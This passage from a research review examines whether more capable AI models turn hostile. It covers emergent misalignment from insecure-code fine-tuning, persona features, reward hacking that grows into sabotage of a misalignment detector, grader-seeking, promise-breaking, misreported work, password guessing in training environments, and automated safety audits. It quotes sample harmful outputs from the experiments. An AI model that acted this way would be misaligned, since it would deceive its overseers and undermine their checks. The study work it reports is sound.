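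RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputed the broader inference in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that readers would take "incoherent" in its ordinary sense, when the researchers meant only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure, even though it would rarely make mistakes. He also thought that the results on model size tended to point in the opposite direction. In the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions.

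In replies to RobertM, members of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post overstated the implications. They revised the post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. One of them still defended the measure, arguing that if a powerful model's rare failures are scattered, its copies are less likely to pursue the same bad outcome together or to keep pursuing it over time. That would be an advantage, since thousands of copies of a model may be running at once.

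The result on reasoning length may be due to the questions rather than the model. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. Longer reasoning would then go with more scattered answers whichever model was answering. Dividing the attempts at each question into long and short ones doesn't rule this out.

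Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave involve steadily optimising one goal. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which language models do very well. Turner came to accept the same objection to his own counting arguments, because training doesn't pick systems at random. A member of Hägele's team answered that developers have to work hard for any useful property, including steady pursuit of a goal. That is true, but they do work hard on that one when they train agents to finish long projects.

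A more serious problem with using these experiments to predict what an AI will want is that most of the errors were wrong answers to quiz questions or failed software repairs. A model that always picks the same wrong answer about enzymes has a high bias, but it doesn't have a bad goal. It probably has a false belief, like the models that repeated superstitions on TruthfulQA. RobertM makes a similar point about the small networks in the valley, which missed the bottom because they couldn't find it. Even perfectly consistent errors would not have been evidence of malevolence.

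Scattered errors are not much evidence against malice either, since a poisoner may still do badly in chemistry exams. Choices can also vary for good reasons. One commenter on RobertM's post observed that in some games the best strategy is to be unpredictable. For example, a footballer who takes penalties to the left and right at random wants to score every time. A malicious AI might similarly vary its methods to avoid being caught, so researchers would have to measure whether people got hurt rather than whether the AI repeated its actions.

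The survival questions come closer to measuring goals. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one of Perez's questions about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical, but it shows the danger of treating a model's single answer about survival as a settled desire.

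RobertM's other main objection is that an AI that hides its aims might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and any errors it made there would reveal nothing about its plans. A member of the team replied that a deceptive system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. That is true in principle, but the researchers would have to measure that outcome, which a multiple-choice test of general knowledge doesn't do.

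Another commenter gave the best defence of the inference. An AI that plans very well and has one fixed wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, because it is always pursuing that goal. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that kind of AI, including a malevolent one. The commenter thought a fair summary would call this evidence extremely weak, which seems about right for 2025 models that were mostly answering quiz questions.

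Future models may also be more coherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein's original essay, argued that training and competition favour general competence, so systems too incoherent to get things done will lose out. The team replied to RobertM that developers try to reduce all errors, whether they come from bias or variance. Both can be right, but neither competition for competence nor efforts to reduce error would correct a badly chosen objective, because a model that achieves it perfectly makes no error that the training can detect.

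## Experiments that train hostile behaviour into models

To learn what it takes to make a model hostile, some researchers have fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of bad example and checked how they behave in other situations. Tests of models as released can't show this. If the same bad training makes larger models hostile more easily, size adds to the risk even if it doesn't produce hostility by itself.

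### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the best-known experiment of this kind, which dates from February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

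Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. Unexpectedly, about 20% of its answers to eight questions unrelated to programming were also harmful, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It advised a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might cause wooziness, suggested a hitman to someone who was fed up with a husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

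For comparison, they also trained some models on secure code and others to comply with harmful requests. Neither kind turned bad. The compliant models helped people who asked for something dangerous but didn't volunteer it. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. That model didn't turn bad either. Since the code was identical, the difference seems to lie in what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program looks like sabotage, unlike helping a teacher who asked for a flawed example.

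*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) complicates that last result. It repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no harmful answers to plain questions. But when the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The teaching request had prevented most of the harmful behaviour, but it had also hidden some of it from tests that used plain questions.

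The headline rates also need some caution. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the researchers chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. GPT-4o's rate also rose from 20% to 65% when Betley's team made the questions look like programming tasks. The effect itself is well established, however. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport instead of code, and reported harmful answers to unrelated prompts between 27% and 35% of the time.

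### Is it malice?

These models come closer to malevolence than anything in the scaling experiments. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article by Betley and colleagues, a referee observed that most writing about AI risk concerns machines that would harm people as a means to something else, such as their own survival. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers instead presented harm as an end in itself, for instance by declaring pleasure in human suffering.

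Betley and colleagues acknowledged plenty of evidence of bad behaviour for its own sake, but they declined to say that the models had bad goals. The behaviour didn't seem directed at anything. A model pursuing a goal should respond to incentives, but in one test, whether the prompt said the model would gain or lose points made no important difference.

That caution seems right. About four in five of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were not harmful, which would be odd in a system with a settled aim of hurting people. The models also only wrote text. But an agent with access to someone's bank account could do real damage by acting maliciously one time in five, whether or not it had such an aim.

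A single score for "misalignment" also mixes very different faults. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models after training on 13 sets of examples. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently. A model that gives reckless advice about kayaking might get the same score as one that recommends enslaving humanity, though only the second sounds malevolent.

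### Larger models and smaller ones

In machine learning, "emergent" describes an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* uses this definition to defend the term "emergent misalignment". GPT-4.1 showed more of the effect than GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini showed almost none, and the older GPT-3.5 showed very little.

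However, small models can show the effect too. In 2025 Edward Turner (not the Alexander Turner of the power-seeking theorems), Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. According to the *Peer Review File*, every model showed the effect. The rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with only 14 billion parameters could reach 40%.

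Part of the reason small models didn't become hostile in the first experiment may be that they couldn't recognise the flaws in the code. A model can't learn about sabotage from code it doesn't recognise as dangerous, but almost any model can tell that it is bad to skip the life jacket in white water. If this explanation is right, capability matters because a model has to understand a bad example before it can generalise from it.

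Schreiber and Goldstein made the widest comparison of sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. They then had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After the secure training, the largest model wrote that it would end the friendship. After the insecure training, it wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two versions measures the harm that the insecure code added. Some of the averages were:

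| Model | Parameters | Added harm (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (an outside estimate) | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.0 |

Across all 13 models, size correlated at 0.67 with the added harm. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein tried bad medical advice on 12 models. It affected all of them, and the correlation with size was 0.90. Recognition therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless small models also miss much of what is wrong with bad medical advice.

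This is the strongest evidence so far that size makes a model easier to corrupt, but the table shows that other factors matter a lot too. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet the finished assistant deteriorated twice as much as the base model. The Llama model's average was higher than that of a Qwen model more than three times its size, though the Llama result was statistically significant in only one of its two runs. Models that behaved better at the start also deteriorated more, perhaps because they had more room to get worse.

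Schreiber and Goldstein think much of the wider damage comes from training for too long. On average, models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before that damage appeared. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, after watching one 32-billion-parameter model during training. Stopping early didn't work for medical advice, where the wider harm appeared when models had learned only about 39% of the task. The advice was itself about hurting patients, so the task was already closer to the wider harm.

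### The villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into many distinct patterns, called features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject or style of writing. From 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad examples. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the original GPT-4o to see which ones made it misbehave.

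Ten features controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. The most powerful one responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it, an otherwise normal GPT-4o answered like a cartoonish villain. Weakening it in the corrupted models suppressed the bad behaviour. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including bad advice given as satire.

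This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues and suggests how training on a narrow task could change a model's behaviour more broadly. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the bad answers more likely. The model could learn thousands of separate coding flaws, but it can improve on all the examples at once by writing more like someone who would sabotage a stranger's program. Such a character would also be hostile on unrelated subjects, such as husbands or humanity. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning after training that rewarded wrong answers.

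Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. They found no general "evil" direction that carried over from one corrupted model to another, and they argue that emergent misalignment is different from a change of persona.

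Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful. If the model had adopted a single malicious persona in every setting, it should have given harmful answers in both cases. The researchers suggest that a model can learn a persona that appears only in certain settings. That would explain why harmful answers depend so much on how closely a prompt resembles the training examples, and why the harm, once it appears, goes well beyond recipes.

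### How much retraining undoes it

Wang and colleagues largely reversed the damage by taking the version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 insecure programs and training it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were harmful. Training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers harmful. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour declined but did not fully return to normal.

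Later work makes the recovery look less complete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but attributed most of this effect to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were evened out, models could go bad and recover repeatedly. Dubiński and colleagues gave a corrupted GPT-4o 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, and it then did well on ordinary questions. When a prompt asked for answers in the form of code, harmful answers were ten times as common, though they still made up only 0.41% of the total.

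Mixing good examples in from the start hid far more of the harmful behaviour. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversation, GPT-4o almost never gave harmful answers to plain questions, but did so 22.3% of the time when the questions were in a coding format. A developer who didn't know about the bad code would have no reason to test the model with questions in that format.

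### From cheating to sabotage

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad behaviour than training on insecure code, because few developers would deliberately train an assistant to write insecure code, while ordinary training can reward hacking by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, they used real coding environments from Claude's development and gave the model information about how to cheat. When it began to cheat, its scores worsened sharply on every test of misalignment, though nobody had trained it to do anything else wrong.

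Some of the new behaviour was directed at the researchers checking the model. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when researchers asked the model to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. This is more worrying than a hostile remark because the model did the damage during a real task. It still isn't clear evidence of malice, since any system that had learned to get past its graders would benefit from a weaker detector.

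Dubiński and colleagues report that standard safety training removed the bad behaviour in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Oddly, it worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, and to leave out this instruction afterwards. This technique, called inoculation prompting, cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The model presumably still learned to cheat, but cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad character, just as writing insecure code for a teacher doesn't. Strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's title. A model that cheats despite such instructions is also practising disobedience.

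The permission apparently has to come with the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then gave it programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment. Inoculation can also fail in the way that retraining does. Dubiński and colleagues used it against training that made GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler. It usually worked when there were no special instructions, but the persona came back under several prompts that shared words with the inoculation, including an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. Their experiments also suggest why Anthropic had more success, because less of the unwanted behaviour remained after inoculation when a model trained on its own answers or on examples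 that included reasoning.

Training a model to cheat doesn't always make it misbehave so broadly. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on their main test for malicious answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only if the prompt said it would be graded and it could see a grader. It seems to have learned to do whatever scores well, which is dangerous in a different way from wanting to hurt people.

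### Do good lessons spread as far?

Betley takes the results on model size to mean that greater capability raises the risk. In Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian news report, he says that more powerful models generalise better, and that this ability lets malice learned in a technical setting spread to unrelated ones.

But generalising is also useful when developers teach a model good behaviour. They can't show it every decent act, so they need it to generalise from a few examples. Astral Codex Ten recalls that some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, thought the insecure-code result might be very good news for this reason.

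There is some evidence that training a model to behave well in one area can improve its behaviour in others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to help with anything, including crime. They then trained it on 500 examples of ordinary help and 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. The model became safer on a broad test of harmful requests, including kinds that the researchers had filtered out of the training examples. The health advice that nearly cured GPT-4o is another example of this effect.

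The two readings are compatible if capability amplifies the effect of the training examples, so that a more capable model behaves better than a small one after good training and worse after bad training. Hacker Opus is a mild counterexample to the idea that bad training always generalises further in more capable models, since it was highly capable and its cheating stayed mostly within graded tasks. The comparison with GPT-4o is loose, though, because the two models had different starting points and different training.

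Even if capability amplifies good and bad lessons equally, developers can't assume that a model will behave well because the good lessons outnumber the bad. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning spread it to other subjects. Wang and colleagues saw openly malicious answers only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, a level at which tests of the model's answers showed no problem.

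An experiment to distinguish the readings would use several sizes of model from one family, all pre-trained on the same text. It would be better to start from models trained to help with anything, like Del Pinal's, because their rate of harmful answers can fall as well as rise, unlike GPT-4o's, which starts at 0%. The researchers would fine-tune one copy of each model on harmful medical advice and another on careful medical advice, stopping when every copy had learned its task equally well. They would then ask unrelated questions, both plainly and in a form that resembles the training examples, and score malicious answers separately from careless ones.

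Suppose training on bad advice raised the rate of malicious answers by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. If training on good advice lowered it by 5 and 20, greater capability would amplify whatever the models learned, and whether they became more malicious would depend on the training examples. If good advice lowered it by only 5 at both sizes, larger models would be easier to corrupt than to improve, and Betley's worry would be justified. Schreiber and Goldstein have run something close to the bad-advice part of this experiment at many model sizes, and Del Pinal and colleagues have run the good-advice part at one.

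The researchers should train a third set of copies on mostly careful advice with a few per cent of harmful advice, because that is closer to what developers do. If malicious answers became more common with size even in these copies, greater complexity would be making models more hostile under fairly ordinary training. To separate the effect of size from that of capability, the researchers could repeat the test on models with equal numbers of parameters, some pre-trained for much longer than others.

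## Studies of models that learn to game their training

In most of the experiments above, researchers supplied the bad examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a faulty scoring method can reward bad ones without anyone noticing. Getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend is called reward hacking.

### How a loophole becomes a habit

Suppose a developer wants a model to write programs that sort lists, and scores each program by running it on the same ten lists every time. A program that just stores those ten lists in sorted order gets full marks but can't sort any other list. A weak model doesn't find this loophole and keeps writing ordinary sorting programs, half of which fail. In, say, one attempt in a hundred, a more capable model works out what the ten lists are and writes a program that stores the answers.

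Training then makes the model use the trick more often. In a simple version of training, each round multiplies how often the model uses a strategy by that strategy's average score. Cheating with stored answers scores 1 and writing ordinary programs averages 0.5, so the odds of cheating double every round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, at which point the model cheats more than half the time. Training could not have strengthened the trick if the model had never tried it.

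Greater capability can also remove the advantage of cheating. If the model's ordinary programs always passed, cheating would score no higher, and training would leave the rate of cheating at one attempt in a hundred. The risk is greatest on tasks where a model is capable enough to cheat but can't do the job properly.

Where people's opinions supply the score, the loophole can be a matter of taste. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed score as a mixture:

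*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Here *r* is the score, *q* is how acceptable the answer really is, *s* is something irrelevant that graders happen to like, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on *q*. If α is 0.6, a careful medical answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 scores 0.62, while a worse but more confident one with *q* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.9 scores 0.78. Training will favour the worse answer once the model can write it. The score can still look sound when developers check it, because the better of two equally confident answers still scores higher.

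### Flawed scores in simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed early on that stronger learners exploit such flaws more. They trained networks to control cars, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed scores for these tasks, trained the networks on those scores alone, then measured performance on the true goal. They varied the networks' number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

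| Simulation | Flawed scores | True performance fell with size | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a car had to join a busy road from a slip road. The goal was to keep the average journey time short, but the score measured average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road and left it there. In a hypothetical example, if nine cars slow from 60 to 50 miles an hour to let in a tenth at the same speed, the average is 50. If the nine stay at 60 and the tenth stands still, the average is 54, even though the tenth never finishes its journey.

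This is harm through indifference at most. The network received only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, so, like Brooks's Roomba, it had no way to represent people.

Strengthening a model in ways other than size also hurt true performance. Longer training eventually lowered it in Riverraid, and finer control of the cars lowered it in the traffic task. Most of the flawed scores correlated strongly and positively with the true goal, so a designer who checked the correlation would probably have approved them.

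Two of the five failures are debatable, though, because some people would prefer the larger network's result. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse only because the true goal included the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger. In the insulin task, the larger network lowered the patient's risk but raised the cost of treatment.

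Riverraid also shows that a flawed score needn't cause trouble as the learner improves, if the easiest way to raise the score still serves the goal. One score rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the real game awards points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they earned more points in the real game too. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start, but real-game scores did not generally fall as networks grew.

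The sudden falls are a problem for anyone who hopes to predict how larger systems will behave by testing small ones. A developer who had tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen cars merging normally.

### Whose approval a model seeks

Pan's networks had no concept of a grader, but language models can read about training and reason about it, so they can aim directly for what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several recent signs that they do. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote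 about it. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, wanted a measurement that didn't depend on what a model writes about its reasons. This is difficult because a model that aims to do what the developers intend and one that aims for the grader's approval behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

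They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies used the first style:

gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

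A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only preferences, not how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply copy another AI's behaviour. As a check, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please.

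They then tested models from successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader on average. The results changed much less across stages when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. At an early stage, the model broke it 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewards honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

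The late-stage model had already broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw the documents, so being told that dishonesty is rewarded changed little. Its dishonesty almost stopped when it was told that honesty is rewarded. This is hard to reconcile with a model that deceives people for the sake of deceiving them. The result could also fit a model that pleases graders to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish such a model from one that cares only about approval.

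The model had the same number of parameters throughout each run, so size can't explain the trend. It became more capable as it trained, but it also had more practice at being scored, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A second result suggests that practice matters a great deal. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift towards the grader of 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the ordinary version, which is the same size.

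### Why training makes some traits more common

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations offer a general framework for such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, approaches the question with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits from one generation to the next. In its standard form it is

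Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

For a model in training, *z* is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, *w* is the attempt's success, and a bar marks an average. The first term, selection, is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to score better. The second, transmission, covers changes in how strongly the same attempt shows the trait. In the sorting example, the trait is storing the answers, and 1% of attempts show it. Dividing the covariance, 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.00495, by the average score, 0.505, gives a first term of about 0.0098. Cheating therefore rises from 1% to just under 2% in one round, which matches the doubling of the odds.

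The paper tests the equation on features, the patterns of internal activity that Wang and colleagues also studied. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps while holding fixed how the features responded to any given text, which made the equation's second term zero. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers predicted the direction of the feature's change but not its size. The features soon levelled off, while the model kept improving at mathematics.

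The selection term is a covariance, so a trait can spread without causing high scores, as long as it accompanies them. For training to produce malevolence, attempts that express a wish to hurt people would have to score better than attempts that don't. Malevolence doesn't raise scores in mathematics or bookkeeping, but it might still spread if the character most willing to cheat were also hostile. That is a plausible reading of the cases where cheating led to sabotage.

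Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy mathematical model, reaches the same hypothesis.

If a model spends 1,000 rounds of practice on one game, a trick specific to that game can be strengthened 1,000 times. If it spends ten rounds on each of 100 games, each specific trick can be strengthened only ten times, but working out what the grader checks is useful in all 1,000 rounds. In the toy model, enough variety makes this general habit, reward-seeking, win even if it was very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in how common the habit is at the start multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

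However, "do what the user wants" is a general strategy too. If every score were accurate, it would do as well as pleasing the grader, so having varied training environments wouldn't by itself favour either strategy. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, training favours patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets them selected, but the outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was beforehand. If a model starts out helpful, doing what the user wants would therefore have an advantage, which each environment with a faulty score would erode.

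### How often Claude cheats in training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often models cheated and were rewarded for it during production training. Another Claude model read samples from every stage of training, looked for attempts to get answers from outside the task's own materials, and judged whether those attempts had earned a reward. On a large family of coding tasks, rewarded cheating occurred in between 0.12% and 0.44% of episodes for each earlier model, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, and in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1.

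False reporting followed a similar pattern. On tasks that all the models shared, Opus 4.6 clearly misreported its own work in 0.59% of episodes, Mythos 5.1 in 0.18%, and other recent models in 0.16% to 0.30%. These rates should have risen if greater capability by itself made models cheat and lie more.

These results are good evidence against an inevitable rise in cheating, but weaker evidence that the models have stopped trying to cheat. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Those figures probably include some innocent searching, because whether an attempt is improper often depends on the context. Very few attempts seem to have succeeded, and better-built environments are a likely reason. Anthropic cautions that some of the comparisons are inexact because it trained each model on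 a different mix of tasks.

The same review found much worse problems in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. About half of those environments rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. Some showed a login page but gave no password, so the model could score only by getting past a barrier it had no permission to pass. Such tasks are the worst case of the sorting problem because the honest approach always fails.

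Anthropic built a test from environments that hadn't had this fault in training, and every production Claude model it tried still guessed at passwords every time. On separate new tests of other kinds of reward hacking, Mythos 5.1's rate was around 15%.

Anthropic had checked these environments for such faults in advance, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, and it hadn't rechecked the old environments when its methods improved. It has since withdrawn the affected environments from future training until it can improve them. It has also found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing power, which suggests that developers can find flaws in scoring without waiting for a stronger model.

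### Bad metrics or too much capability?

In an October 2026 article for Social Europe, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that recent misbehaviour by AI agents comes from how they are trained, not from models being too advanced. Their training relentlessly optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, benchmark scores and the share of tasks completed. He says this produces "distorted intelligence", which cheats, flatters and confidently gives wrong answers. He compares AI to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, whereas many people see a supercar that wants to take the wheel from its driver.

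Much of the evidence supports him. Extra training made o3 favor its grader without changing the model's size. The password-guessing came from tasks that rewarded it. Successful cheating in Claude's coding tasks was rarest in one of the most capable models, which capability alone doesn't easily explain.

But Pan's experiments varied the learner and kept the metric the same. Average speed was a harmless metric when small neural networks controlled the traffic, but a bad one when large networks did. Anthropic's computer-use environments likewise held up when checked with weaker models but failed with stronger ones. Gaming requires both a flawed metric and a learner capable of exploiting it, so the metric is not the only cause. The metric, which Acemoglu blames, is easier to fix than the learner, but it has to be fixed again as models improve.

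He also suspects that each new round of specialised training distorts the rest of the model, leaving a "brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it, though he admits nobody can be sure. Cheating on code can spread to other behaviour, but the falling rates at Anthropic are evidence against a steady decline towards collapse.

Acemoglu proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that each work in one well-defined domain. A simple metric isn't necessarily hard to game, since Pan's traffic controller gamed average speed. Specialisation looks more promising. If van der Weij and colleagues are right about variety, a model trained on one kind of work is less likely to learn a general habit of pleasing graders, and a traffic controller that cheats can't also cheat at banking. But a specialised model can still cheat within its own domain. A model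 that did only legal work could learn to invent precedents if the people scoring its briefs never looked them up.

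## Safety audits of successive frontier models

Developers also test how a model behaves outside training before they release it, and they publish many of the results in system cards. If greater capability made models more inclined to harm people, a company's newest and most capable model should usually do worse in these tests than the one before. Anthropic is convenient to check because it released several models between April and November 2026 and compared them with one another as it went.

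### How an automated audit works

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model, the investigator, tests another, the target. The investigator tries to draw out bad behaviour by simulating everyone and everything the target interacts with. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

To test whether a model hides its mistakes, researchers might describe a bookkeeping assistant that has paid the same invoice twice. The investigator writes the target model's instructions, plays the manager who asks how the month went, and invents the bank records the target sees when it looks something up. If the target admits the mistake at once, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try again with an angrier manager.

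Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 using about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. It gave each description to two different investigators, which made about 2,300 investigations per model, and a single investigation could contain dozens of conversations. In some investigations, the model being tested worked on a real computer isolated from other systems. The judge scored several dozen traits, including flattery, deception of users and attempts at self-preservation, on a scale up to 10.

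The headline measure, "misaligned behaviour", covers both helping people do harm and doing harm unprompted, so a model can score worse by becoming more obedient. A narrower measure, "evidence of misaligned goals", comes closer to measuring malevolence. It covers signs that a model is inclined to work against its users, Anthropic or anyone else. Even this measure doesn't isolate malice, because a model might undermine its users to avoid being switched off.

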